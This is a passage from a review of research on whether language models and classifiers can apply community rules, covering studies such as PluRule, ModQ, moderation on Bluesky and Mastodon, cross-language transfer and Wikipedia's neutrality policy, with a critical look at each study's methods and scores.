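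In accuracy, GPT-5.2 is only slightly better than a trivial baseline, as the paper says, but the baseline gets its 50% without identifying any violations, while GPT-5.2 identifies the exact rule for 43% of them. Communities in the source data had about 7.5 rules each, so a random guess would be right roughly 12% of the time. Always choosing the community's civility rule would do little better, since about one in six violations falls under such a rule.

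The researchers also tried counting violations twice as heavily as compliant comments, and report that this makes the results worse for every model. GPT-5.2's score falls to 52.9%, but the baseline falls much further, to 33.3%, so GPT-5.2's lead grows from about 8 points to about 20.

The Thinking version of Qwen scores below the baseline on accuracy because it flags many more comments that broke no rule. But it identifies the right rule nearly as often as GPT-5.2 does, and much more often than the Instruct version, so its low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean reasoning is unhelpful. Whether catching more violations is worth the extra false flags depends on whether a moderator will review them.

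GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 28% of compliant comments, which would be a serious problem if nobody reviewed its flags. Violations are rare on Reddit, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 2 comments in 100 broke a rule and GPT-5.2 flagged both, along with 28% of the other 98, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The real figure might be higher, because PluRule takes its compliant comments from discussions where someone else broke a rule, and those are harder to judge than ordinary conversation.

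The surrounding conversation made surprisingly little difference. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% in PluRule's "comment only" condition, which already includes the subreddit's description and all its rules, and 57.7% with everything except images. Adding images didn't raise the score. The small gain from context doesn't contradict the NormVio experiments, where the most useful context was the subreddit's name.

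### Which rules are hardest

Kachwala and colleagues grouped the rules into 27 clusters by meaning and found large differences between them. The table gives GPT-5.2's accuracy for some of the clusters, with Mazzoni and Failla's counts of the test-set violations in each.

| Type of rule | Violations in the test set | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | 467 | 69% |
| Self-promotion | 385 | 63% |
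| Keeping a topic to one thread | 24 | 62% |
| Piracy | 66 | 60% |
| Providing evidence | 46 | 47% |
| Reposts | 83 | 44% |
| Low effort | 21 | 43% |
| Location | 25 | 30% |

Across all the clusters, a model's accuracy on a type of rule is only weakly related to how widespread that type is. Kachwala and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. The correlation ranged from 0.11 to 0.40 and was statistically significant for only one of the models. The researchers nevertheless infer that models detect violations of universal rules but fail on those that need local knowledge. GPT-5.2 does do well on civility and self-promotion, the two most widespread kinds of rule. But it does almost as well on rules about piracy and about keeping a topic to one thread, which are much less common than rules about self-promotion.

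Some of the low scores are also very uncertain. The score for low-effort rules is based on 21 violations and 21 compliant comments, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and the true score could easily be above the baseline. The score for location rules is low enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, even with so few cases.

Another explanation for the pattern is that only some violations are visible in the comment itself. A model can read an insult directly, but recognising a repost requires knowing what other people posted before, and PluRule doesn't supply that history. The researchers acknowledge the same problem with ban evasion and repeat offenders. A model that fails on such cases may still understand the rule.

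### Old comments and present-day rules

The moderators in PluRule wrote their comments between 2005 and early 2023, but the rules date from November 2025. Subreddits change a lot in that time. Van Koevering and colleagues sorted subreddits into seven types and found that a typical subreddit had changed type about once by July 2023, and those in the most changeable groups about twice.

Kachwala and colleagues say that some of their matches may be anachronistic for this reason. The labels are probably affected least, because a comment entered the dataset only if it closely resembled a rule that still exists, which excludes rules that moderators have since abandoned. The other answer options are more worrying because they can include rules added after the comment was removed. Suppose a moderator removed an accusation of shilling in 2016 under "Be civil", and the subreddit later added a separate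 rule against calling people shills. A model that picks the newer, more specific rule from today's list will be marked wrong, although a moderator would now agree with it.

Compliant comments have a similar problem. A joke that was acceptable in 2015 may break a 2020 rule against low-effort comments. If the model flags the joke, the flag counts as a false accusation. The human check of 100 labels could not reveal either kind of error, because the researchers chose rules from the same present-day lists.

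Leibmann and colleagues collected archived subreddit rules from 2018 to 2023, including at least monthly snapshots for 2,316 subreddits. A version of PluRule restricted to these subreddits and years would be smaller, but it could show how much of GPT-5.2's error comes from the mismatch.

### An earlier test with GPT-3.5

Researchers began giving language models a community's rules and asking them to moderate soon after ChatGPT was released. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 for 95 of the 100 subreddits in Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data. For each subreddit, they sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that stayed up, and asked the model whether it would remove them. They too used the rules Reddit supplied at the time of their study, so the model judged comments from 2016 and 2017 by later rules.

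In the median subreddit, GPT-3.5 agreed with the moderators 64% of the time. It was right about 83% of the comments it chose to remove, but it caught only 40% of the comments that moderators removed. Its accuracy was highest on r/movies, at 82%, and lowest on r/askscience, at 38.5%. In r/askscience it caught 11% of removals, and moderators had removed 87% of the comments it flagged. On an evenly split sample those numbers imply an accuracy of about 55%, so either the sample was not balanced or one of the figures is wrong. The low share of removals it caught fits the evidence that r/askscience's moderators enforce standards of scientific explanation more than politeness.

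These scores are not comparable with PluRule's because GPT-3.5 only had to output yes or no. It also predicted which rules a comment broke, but the researchers could not check those predictions because the data did not record the moderators' reasons. PluRule's main advance is making such predictions testable.

Kumar and colleagues also read 244 of GPT-3.5's errors in r/worldnews. They agreed with the model in 48% of the cases where it flagged for removal a comment that moderators had left up. One of these comments called another user an idiot, with an expletive, in a subreddit that bans personal attacks. When the model failed to flag a comment that moderators had removed, the researchers disagreed with the moderators in 16% of cases.

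In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues corrected 35% of GPT-3.5's errors by showing it the comment that each misjudged comment was replying to. This is compatible with the PluRule result, where adding the whole discussion improved GPT-5.2's accuracy by just over a point, because Kumar and colleagues repeated the test only on errors. Any change to the prompt will flip some answers, and in their test a flip could only turn a wrong answer into a right one. They did not report how many correct answers the extra context would have made wrong. Kachwala and colleagues re-ran every case for PluRule, so their smaller figure is the better estimate of the net effect, at least for a newer model.

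With the same prompts, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 caught 63% of removals and the June version caught 40%, while accuracy fell only from 68% to 63%. The newer version was less likely to remove anything, but that change doesn't show how well either version understood the rules.

### Rules alone, or rules with precedents

Mazzoni and Failla tested whether past decisions supply information that the rules leave out. They used Jev and Laya, an open-source model of the same type. Each model chose from a subreddit's complete list of rules, first with only the rules and then with five precedents as well. The precedents were the five comments from the same subreddit most similar to the one in question, each labeled with the rule it broke or as breaking none. Because the answer options stayed the same, the researchers could attribute any difference to the precedents.

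They ran this on the six subreddits with the most data, including r/changemyview, r/israelpalestine and r/excel. These six supply almost half of the violations in PluRule. They also ran it on the official test set, where precedents could come only from the training data. The table gives Jev's results in percent.

| Information given to Jev | Six subreddits: accuracy | Names the right rule | Recognises compliant comments | Test set: accuracy | Names the right rule | Recognises compliant comments |
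|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 52.7 | 37.1 | 68.3 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| Rules and precedents | 65.1 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Precedents only | 72.5 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 58.3 | 26.5 | 90.0 |

In the six large subreddits, precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 12.35 points. Jev recognised compliant comments about as often as before, so the gain came almost entirely from naming the right rule more often when a comment broke one. On the test set, the gain was 5.20 points. Laya's accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the first experiment and rose by 1.4 in the second. Given only the rules, Laya had named the right one for less than 4% of violations in each experiment, so it may have been too weak to use examples.

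The bottom row of the table is misleading. With precedents only, Jev could choose only from the rules that appeared in the five examples, plus "No rules broken". This made the question easier when the examples included the right rule and impossible when they didn't. Jev's 58.3% on the test set is slightly higher than GPT-5.2's best score, but Jev named the right rule for only about a quarter of violations and answered "No rules broken" for nearly everything else.

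The gain on the test set is smaller partly because many communities have no precedents. PluRule contains 1,128 subreddits with only one violation each, and all of these are in the test set, where they make up 40% of the cases. If precedents made no difference in those subreddits, the average gain in the others was about 8.6 points.

For the six large subreddits, the precedents could come from anywhere in the data, including comments later than the one Jev was judging. Mazzoni and Failla therefore repeated the experiment on 637 test cases, taking precedents only from the training data. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 67.5%, so the gain did not depend on using test cases as examples for one another. Neither experiment rules out the possibility that some precedents came from the same discussion as the comment being judged, where one moderator had dealt with several offenders at once. Copying such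 a decision would require little understanding of the community's norms.

The simplest way precedents can help is by showing which rules moderators actually use. When Mazzoni and Failla removed every rule that was never broken in the data, and gave Jev no precedents, its accuracy in the six subreddits rose from 52.7% to 59.3%. So just knowing which rules moderators had ever cited gave about half the improvement that precedents did. Adding precedents to the shorter list raised accuracy by another 8 points, to 67.5%, which suggests that the content of the examples also mattered.

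A model might need that content in r/santamonica. Rule 6 mentions "paid shills", but the comment does not use the phrase, so a reader has to decide whether "You must work for Dell" amounts to the same accusation. An earlier case in which a moderator cited Rule 6 against a comment like "How much is the developer paying you?" would settle that question. It would also show that moderators prefer this rule to the general one about respect.

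So the written rules seem to capture only part of what moderators enforce in these communities, and their past decisions seem to capture more. How much more is uncertain, because a stronger model might infer from the rules some of what Jev needed examples to learn. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% on the test set using the comment, the subreddit's description and its rules, while Jev scored 53.6% even with both rules and precedents. Kachwala and colleagues suggest giving models past decisions as a next step, but did not try it with GPT-5.2.

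Precedents also have to be available. In a slightly different version of the experiment, run on the test set, Jev scored 38.1% on low-effort rules both with and without precedents. The training data contained an example of the same rule being broken for only 29% of those cases. The rules with the least clear wording about what counts as a violation therefore don't necessarily have the most cases to learn from.

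### When the written policy is longer

Written instructions do better on Bluesky, a social network with one policy for all users. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe. They compared giving a model the policy with giving it brief definitions of each label and ten typical past decisions for each. They liken the two approaches to civil law, which relies on codes, and common law, which relies on earlier rulings. On randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples.

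The Bluesky policy is about 3,000 words long. Its label definitions take up 242 of those words, and models given only the definitions flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed instructions about what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. A typical subreddit rule, such as "Be civil", is more like one of the short definitions. Precedents helped Jev on Reddit, perhaps because they showed what the rules cover and exempt, as the detailed instructions do on Bluesky.

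An important weakness of the comparison, however, is that Majumdar and colleagues set the correct answers on Bluesky themselves by applying the platform's published labels, whereas PluRule's answers came from the communities' moderators. This gives a written policy an advantage on Bluesky, because the people who set the answers there also worked from written definitions and had no local customs to draw on. The random sample also contained only about 27 unsafe posts, far too few to distinguish 0.60 from 0.59.

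The two studies got different results from using similar examples. Majumdar and colleagues found that models did much worse when shown the past violations most similar to the post in question, whereas Mazzoni and Failla chose precedents by similarity and saw improvements. This is probably because the similar examples on Bluesky were all posts that the platform had labelled as violations, which made the post being judged look like a violation too. Mazzoni and Failla's precedents also included acceptable messages. When they tried their method on the Bluesky posts, with a mix of safe and unsafe examples, Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. Models apparently need similar examples of both acceptable and unacceptable posts to learn what a community allows.

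As of early October 2026, no general-purpose language model newer than GPT-5.2 appears to have a published score on PluRule, and Mazzoni and Failla still use the original PluRule results for comparison. Majumdar and colleagues tested GPT-5.2's successor, GPT-5.6, on Bluesky. With the full policy, its F1 score on random posts was 0.41, well below Gemini 3.5 and also below two open models, mainly because more than two thirds of the posts it flagged were harmless. This doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would choose between a subreddit's rules, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model would have solved the problem.

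## Transfer to new communities, rules and languages

Advice about a sore knee is welcome on r/AskDocs but against the rules of r/bodyweightfitness, which bans medical advice. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair of subreddits to illustrate how community rules differ. A model trained on removals from both could learn the difference, but a new subreddit has no removals to train on, so a model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere.

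A new subreddit may have only familiar rules, such as a ban on insults, in which case the model mainly has to work out how strictly people there apply them. It may also have a rule unlike any in the training data, such as r/science's requirement that research be less than six months old, or its members may write in a language absent from the training data. A model could handle one of these cases and fail at the others, so they need separate tests.

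### Pooling other communities' decisions

Crossmod (2019) was an early attempt to use moderation decisions from some communities to help others. It combined predictions from classifiers trained on removals in the 100 subreddits in Chandrasekharan and colleagues' study to advise moderators elsewhere. If most of the classifiers flag a comment, a new subreddit's moderators have some reason to look at it, even if they have never removed anything.

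Pooling works best for norms that most communities share. A simple count of the classifiers' votes does not depend on a subreddit's rules, so it would give r/AskDocs and r/bodyweightfitness the same result in the sore knee example. It would also repeat any mistake the classifiers share, such as treating self-mockery as an insult.

Ye and colleagues trained a single classifier on pooled comments from 48 English-language subreddits, without giving it the subreddits' rules, and examined its predictions for 1,000 removed comments and 1,000 that had stayed up. It caught about 80% of the removed comments that offensive-language detectors rated offensive, but only about 42% of the others. Since the others made up more than four fifths of the removals, the classifier missed about half of all removed comments. It had trained on these subreddits, so it would probably do worse on new ones with unusual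 rules.

Pooling only similar subreddits might help, but the evidence is mixed. When Ye and colleagues combined r/judaism with r/islam, one model's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68, and adding r/christianity made little further difference. When they combined r/naruto with r/anime, another model's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.31, far worse than guessing. They drew the test comments from the combined group each time, so the test changed along with the training data, and the experiment does not show that decisions from r/islam help a model moderate r/judaism.

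### How ModQ uses a list of rules

Samory and Pamfile's *Asking for It* introduces ModQ, a system that takes a community's full list of rules as part of its input, so in principle it can moderate a new community without further training. Both versions of ModQ are built on BERT, which is small enough to run on modest hardware.

Suppose a community has the rules "1. Be kind", "2. No advertising" and "3. News articles only", and somebody comments "20% off everything in my shop today". ModQ-Extract receives the comment and all three rules as one text, and predicts where the applicable rule starts and ends. If it marks the words "No advertising", its answer is Rule 2. If the marked words run across two rules, its answer is the rule they cover most fully. ModQ-Select instead pairs the comment with each rule, scores each pair and chooses the rule with the highest score.

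A model trained this way could take a shortcut by memorising that a certain community's moderators usually cite Rule 2. To prevent this in ModQ-Extract, Samory and Pamfile shuffled the rules during training, gave them random numbers and left one out each time. Sometimes the missing rule was the right answer, so the model also had to learn from lists that did not contain it.

### Training on Reddit and Lemmy

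The Reddit data are NormVio's removed comments and comparison comments, about 51,000 in total from 2,264 communities. NormVio does not include complete rule lists, and Reddit's restrictions on data access kept Samory and Pamfile from collecting them all. They reconstructed each list from the rules mentioned in the dataset, so any rule that no moderator had cited there is missing from the options. On average, a comment came with only three rules.

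Samory and Pamfile's second source was Lemmy, a network of independently run servers whose communities resemble subreddits. Lemmy publishes its moderation logs, including moderators' reasons. They collected 19,016 removed comments with reasons from 413 communities, leaving out mass removals and comments that moderators later restored. They added 21,518 comments chosen at random from those that had stayed up in the same communities.

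The logs also included each community's description at the time of the removal, and Lemmy communities usually post their rules there. This avoids PluRule's problem of matching old comments to present-day rules. GPT-4o extracted the rules from the descriptions, with 86.9% accuracy on 100 rule lists that the researchers checked by hand. In 80% of cases the moderator had cited a rule by number. For the rest, the researchers matched the moderator's reason to the rule closest in meaning, and found no errors in the 50 matches they checked.

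ModQ was compared with a NormVio classifier that uses the comment and the community's name, and with a version of CPL-NoViD that does not see the earlier conversation. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, had a separate model for each community. The table gives F1 scores, first averaged over ten categories of rule and then for recognising "safe" comments, which broke no rule.

| Model | Reddit, rule categories | Reddit, safe | Lemmy, rule categories | Lemmy, safe |
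|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CPL-NoViD, without conversation | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| NormVio | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ModQ-Extract | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ModQ-Select | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Reddit and Lemmy scores probably use different measures. Samory and Pamfile describe them all as macro-F1, but random guessing about a rare category should score close to 0.5 on that measure, as it does on Reddit. The lower scores for random guessing on Lemmy look more like the F1 score for the category alone.

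ModQ-Select is about five points better than NormVio on Reddit's rule categories but only one point better on Lemmy's. Naive Bayes, which doesn't use the rules, comes within seven points of ModQ-Select on Lemmy. Each Lemmy community contributed almost 100 comments on average, which was evidently enough to predict much of what its moderators remove from word counts alone. On Reddit the average was about 22, and Naive Bayes did no better than guessing. So giving a model the rules seems to help most in communities with few past decisions to train on, such as new ones.

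CPL-NoViD scored low on Reddit partly because it was tested with the full list of rules instead of just one, and without the conversation. It still beat both versions of ModQ on content rules and on rules against publishing private details.

### Unseen communities and unseen rules

Before training, Samory and Pamfile set aside all the data from 20 randomly chosen communities and, separately, all the data for 20 randomly chosen rules. They report results on this held-out data only for Lemmy. All the models did worse than in the main test, but both versions of ModQ still outperformed NormVio and CPL-NoViD in nearly every category. The gap was larger for unseen rules than for unseen communities. That makes sense in NormVio's case, since its input doesn't include the text of the rules and so gives it no information about what a new rule requires.

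The 20 communities were new to the model, but it may have been trained on similar rules. Kiene and colleagues found that leaders in the Fediverse, the wider network to which Lemmy belongs, often copy rules from other servers. A politics community on one server may therefore have nearly the same rules as a politics community on another. If the model was trained on one of them, its success on the other would be useful to moderators but might show only that it can apply familiar rules in a new community.

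The test of unseen rules has a similar weakness. Samory and Pamfile define a rule by both its wording and its community, so holding out "No racism" from one community leaves the same words in the training data if another community uses them. The training data also included other decisions by the same moderators. A stricter test would hold out every rule on one topic, such as the age of sources, and then test the model on one of them.

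### Why ModQ seems to beat GPT-5.2

ModQ-Select's scores above 0.8 look far better than GPT-5.2's 58% accuracy on PluRule, even though ModQ-Select uses BERT, a much older and smaller model. Training explains part of the difference. ModQ learned from tens of thousands of moderator decisions, and in the main test most of these came from the same communities as the test comments. GPT-5.2 had only its general training and the prompt.

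ModQ's test was also easier. ModQ chose among an average of three rules on Reddit and six on Lemmy, fewer than communities in PluRule's source data had. The Reddit lists left out rules that no moderator had cited, and a similar cut made PluRule easier for Jev. Lemmy's safe comments were sampled at random, which makes them easier to tell from violations than PluRule's paired comments.

ModQ and PluRule differ most in scoring. ModQ chooses an individual rule, but its published scores measure only whether that rule belongs to the right category. If a moderator cited "No personal attacks" and the model chose "Be civil", it can get full credit, but it would get none under PluRule's scoring. Categories also overlap on Lemmy, where the average removed comment belongs to 2.7 of them and 80% of removals count as violations of meta-rules, a broad category that includes general expectations about behaviour.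 A model could therefore do well on Lemmy while often naming the wrong rule.

For these reasons, the results don't show that a small trained model applies a community's rules better than a large prompted one. Samory and Pamfile did not test a large language model on their data. A fair comparison would be to run both kinds of model on the held-out Lemmy communities and count how often each identifies the exact rule.

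### The Jigsaw competition

In 2025 Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, ran a public competition on community rules through Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests. According to THEJOAI's *Jigsaw*, a summary of the competition, entrants had to predict the probability that a Reddit comment violated a given rule. Their programs could run for up to 12 hours, without internet access. The data combined moderated comments with hypothetical rules, so the correct answer was not necessarily what a community's own moderators had decided.

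*Jigsaw 15th Solution* (2025), a set of slides by s.konishi, reports that the fifteenth-place team scored 0.927 out of 1. The team combined seven models and trained most of them on the competition's test file while the program was running. This training needs labelled cases, which the test file presumably supplied as examples for each rule. According to the slides, several of the top teams used the same approach.

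A high score under these conditions is weak evidence that a model can apply a rule from its text alone, because the models could learn from a rule's examples before making their predictions, even if the rule was missing from the original training data. One of the seven models was not trained for the task and relied on searching for comments with similar meanings. It scored 0.877, compared with 0.914 for the best single model, so comparing a comment with examples was enough for most of the score. This fits Mazzoni and Failla's finding that precedents help, and suggests that a new community could get useful advice by supplying a few examples with each rule.

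### Language models on Mastodon

La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) report the most favourable results for prompted models in *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*. They gave six open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, posts from Mastodon servers along with each server's rules. None of the models had been trained on these servers' decisions. Each model rated a post's compliance from 0 to 5, justified its rating and, where appropriate, suggested how to improve the post. The sample contained 50,800 English posts, made up of the 50 most and 50 least popular eligible posts from each server.

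Mastodon doesn't release past moderation decisions, so La Cava and Tagarelli could not check the ratings against what moderators did. They first measured how far the models agreed with one another, using Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The six models scored 0.253, which La Cava and Tagarelli describe as fair, and they conclude that the models understand the rules in similar ways. But three of the six are based on models from the same company, Mistral, and all six may share ideas of decency that have nothing to do with a server's rules. Rating the same post under two different servers' rules would show whether the rules changed the answer.

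They also asked 30 people with expertise in Mastodon or community moderation to assess 30 posts, chosen to represent low and high ratings equally. For each post, the experts read all six models' answers, picked the best one and rated how well its compliance score matched their own view. These ratings were typically above 4 out of 5. However, an expert could dislike five answers and still give the sixth full marks, and a server would probably run only one model. Reading the models' justifications first may also have influenced the experts' opinions, and the experts were not judging on behalf of the servers where the posts appeared.

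One of the study's examples shows why a server's actual decision matters. A user wrote that they would happily endorse "a slut for President" because they judge candidates by their values and work. They also wrote that consenting adults should sleep with as many people as they like. The server bans sexism, and one model rated the post compliant. La Cava and Tagarelli count this as a mistake because the post contains a sexist term. But the user was arguing against judging people by their sex lives, and some moderators who oppose sexism would leave the post up. Without a record of the server's decision, we can't tell which model had learned its norm.

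Other results suggest that the models partly applied standards of their own. The servers with the lowest average ratings were typically devoted to sexual or other sensitive material, which their own rules may allow. Across all posts, those marked as sensitive received slightly lower ratings, with a correlation of about −0.2. When a server had only a vague rule such as "be good", the models sometimes recommended conventionally good behaviour that did not suit the community. A model that does this will look competent on most servers, because most have conventional rules, but will fail on unusual ones.

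### From English to other languages

Samory and Pamfile used only English text, as did La Cava and Tagarelli. Ye and colleagues tested transfer between languages with 1.8 million Reddit comments collected over three weeks, noting which ones moderators removed. The comments came from 48 subreddits in English, three in German, three in French and two in Spanish. Moderators had removed 1.85% of the English test comments, 0.86% of the German, 0.66% of the Spanish and 0.23% of the French.

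The classifiers were trained only on the English subreddits and applied to those in other languages in three ways. To classify a German comment, for example, the first method uses a multilingual model trained only on English removals. The second uses a translation program to turn the comment into English for an English model. The third translates the English training comments into German and trains a German model on them. The table gives the AUC for each method.

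| Method | English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual model | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Test comments translated into English | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Training comments translated from English | – | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

With the first two methods, the classifiers ranked comments in the other languages about as well as they ranked English ones. The four languages therefore seem to share some signs of an unwelcome comment. The French scores are uncertain, though, because only about 115 comments in the French test (0.23%) had been removed.

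Training on translated comments worked less well, and in French it did no better than guessing. Ye and colleagues suggest that translation errors do more harm in training than in testing. The French model also scored only 0.53 on the English comments, so it had learned very little to transfer, and its failure is not evidence that French-speaking communities have different norms.

An AUC of 0.67 is also low. At the real removal rates, the multilingual model's macro-F1 was about 0.50 in every language, almost exactly the score of a model that never removes anything. On samples with equal numbers of removed and kept comments, the best F1 scores were between 0.58 and 0.65. These results show some ability to rank comments, but moderators could hardly rely on it.

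The study does not show which norms transferred. By the researchers' hand count, about 72% of removed comments across the four languages were not offensive, and the mix of offensive types was similar in each. The English results suggest that the classifier was much better at catching offensive comments than other violations, and the same may be true in German or French, but Ye and colleagues did not break down each language's errors by type. The classifier also never received the communities' rules, including any local ones.

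They also did not train a model on German removals and test it on German comments, which would have shown how much the English-trained classifier missed. Kim and colleagues found that local training did better than pooled training in English. The results also combine r/france with r/quebec, which share a language but not a country, so they cannot separate the effect of language from that of place. Whether language can stand for culture at all is a separate question.

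## Wikipedia's neutrality policy as a norm for language models

Wikipedia's Neutral Point of View (NPOV) policy gives a model far more guidance than a subreddit rule such as "Be civil." The policy is several thousand words long and includes many examples. Editors have also written an FAQ, a tutorial, and advice on controversial topics, and they discuss hard cases on a public noticeboard. If a written explanation were enough to teach a model a norm, a model should be able to learn this one.

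### What the policy requires

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires articles to represent fairly all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a subject, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) divide this requirement into tone and due weight in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*. An article with the right tone does not state that genocide is evil, though it may report that a named person said so. It also states undisputed facts plainly, rather than writing that a source "believes" the sky is blue. Due weight concerns how much space each view gets. The article on the Earth does not mention modern belief in a flat Earth, because only a tiny minority holds it.

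Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy does not require an article to give both sides equal space or settle on a middle position, though many people would call an article neutral if it did either. An early version of the policy included a warning that its use of the word was "different from the common understanding".

In a subreddit, a few moderators decide whether a message breaks a rule, but on Wikipedia one editor can reword a sentence, another can change it back, and the two may argue about it on the article's talk page. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an article on clean coal technology, whose 39 facts were rewritten 142 times in three years. Johnson and colleagues point out that an article can become more balanced overall even when individual edits are slanted. A single edit is therefore one person's attempt to apply the policy,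 and other editors may disagree with it.

### Recognising biased sentences

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models could apply the part of the policy about tone. They used the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, a collection of edits made between 2004 and 2019 for which editors gave neutrality as the reason. For each edit, the corpus labels the old wording "biased" and the new wording "neutral".

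The researchers gave 300 of these texts, half of each kind, to GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium. In every prompt, they told the model to act as an expert editor, classify the text as neutral or biased, and count even a slight violation as bias. One version of the prompt gave no definition of neutrality. Another listed the policy's five main principles, such as not stating opinions as facts. A third focused on language and included warnings against, for instance, stereotypes and wording that implies how believable a statement is. The researchers ran each version with and without ten labelled examples on the same topic.

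On average, the models were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 did best, with an average of 61%. It reached the study's highest score, 64%, when given twenty examples with explanations written by a model. That test used only about 90 texts, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. Including the policy in the prompt made no significant difference for any model.

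The models also made different kinds of mistakes. ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the texts biased without examples, while Mistral-Medium too often called biased texts neutral. GPT-4's errors were split evenly between the two kinds. With ten examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 59% of the texts biased, but its accuracy rose by less than two points. It had learned roughly how often to answer "biased" without getting much better at identifying the biased texts. The examples were chosen at random, unlike the closely matched precedents that helped Jev on PluRule.

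Some of the errors were real failures to apply the policy. One text reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 classified the text as biased on the grounds that it presented an opinion as a fact, although the text attributed the opinion to the advertisement. The models were most often right when a text contained an obviously subjective word such as "brilliant", but they sometimes reacted to such words even when the text was only reporting someone else's use of them.

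Other errors are harder to blame on the models. One sentence labeled as biased in the corpus says that "they" can see far across Lake Michigan on a clear day. An editor who knew the article may have had a good reason to change it, but hardly anyone could guess that reason from the sentence alone. The "neutral" labels have a similar weakness, because an editor who fixes one phrase may leave another that also violates the policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that edits unrelated to bias had very little effect, but that check doesn't cover these problems. They also didn't ask experienced editors to classify the same texts, so it is unclear how far above 64% a person could score.

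Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, urge caution in using general-purpose language models to judge neutrality. They report that models trained specifically on editors' past corrections have generally done well at judging tone. These models may have learned patterns in editors' decisions that the policy's text does not convey.

### Rewriting a sentence about Java

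In a second experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4 that a text was biased and asked for a neutral version. GPT-4 either rewrote the text directly or used a method called Constitutional AI, in which it first critiqued the text based on the policy and then revised it. Half of the prompts also included an instruction to change as few words as possible. The researchers compared 800 rewrites of 200 texts with the changes that Wikipedia's editors had made.

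One of the texts was an ungrammatical sentence about a language spoken on Java. The table compares the original with the editor's version and two by GPT-4.

| Part of the sentence | Original | Editor | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, after a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Unfortunately" | "Nowadays" | Removed | Removed |
| How often people use the language | "rarely" | Unchanged | Unchanged | "less commonly" |
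| Reason | "especially because they think out of date" | Unchanged | "possibly because it is perceived as out of date" | "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences" |

The researchers scored the rewrites by the words they removed, ignoring very common words such as "they". If *A* is the set of words that GPT-4 removed and *B* is the set that the editor removed, then

recall = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*B*| and precision = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

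The editor removed only "Unfortunately". GPT-4's direct version removed that word along with "especially" and "think", so its recall was 100% and its precision 33%. Across all the rewrites, recall averaged 79% and precision 37%. GPT-4 added or removed about 14 words per text, compared with about 4 for the editors. It also added more words than it removed, while editors did the opposite.

The 79% recall is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that replaced every word would have a recall of 100%. When GPT-4 rewrote directly, with instructions to change as little as possible, its recall fell to 67% and its precision rose to 47%. Removing a word also does not always make a text more neutral. In a caption that called a photographer "noted", GPT-4 replaced the word with a longer phrase about how widely recognised he was.

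An experienced editor could accept the removal of "Unfortunately" and still object to both of GPT-4's versions of the Java sentence. If a source says people avoid the language because they find it old-fashioned, "possibly" makes an established fact sound like a guess. The phrase about "linguistic preferences" replaces that reason with a vague one. If no source supports the original reason, the sentence needs a citation or a correction, and softer wording would hide the problem.

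A reader who sees only the sentence would probably prefer GPT-4's direct version, which no longer sounds regretful, is more cautious, and corrects the English. The study asked 147 paid participants, recruited online in the United States, to compare rewrites of 44 texts, though it does not report how they rated this sentence. After a short introduction to neutral language, they saw an editor's version and one of GPT-4's without knowing which was which. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral in about 70% of comparisons and as more fluent in 61%.

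The preference persisted in a pilot study where participants could rate the two versions as equal, and among participants who had answered all the training questions correctly. But better grammar may have made GPT-4's versions seem more neutral. The participants also had no access to the rest of the article or its sources, so they could not tell whether GPT-4 had changed a fact.

### Tests since 2024

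GPT-4 and the other models in these experiments date from early 2024 or before. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the detection test with current models, so its scores are weak evidence of what those models can do.

In a newer study, *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from later in 2024, rewrite similar biased texts from Wikipedia. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared words and phrases, to measure how closely its rewrites matched editors' versions. On English sentences, adding a description of the policy and five examples of editors' rewrites raised the score from 0.34 to 0.55. A separate classifier rated 91% of the rewrites neutral, only one percentage point more than with a minimal prompt. So the examples mainly brought the model's wording closer to the editors'. Since editors usually change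 only a few words, a model can achieve much of that gain by leaving more of the sentence alone.

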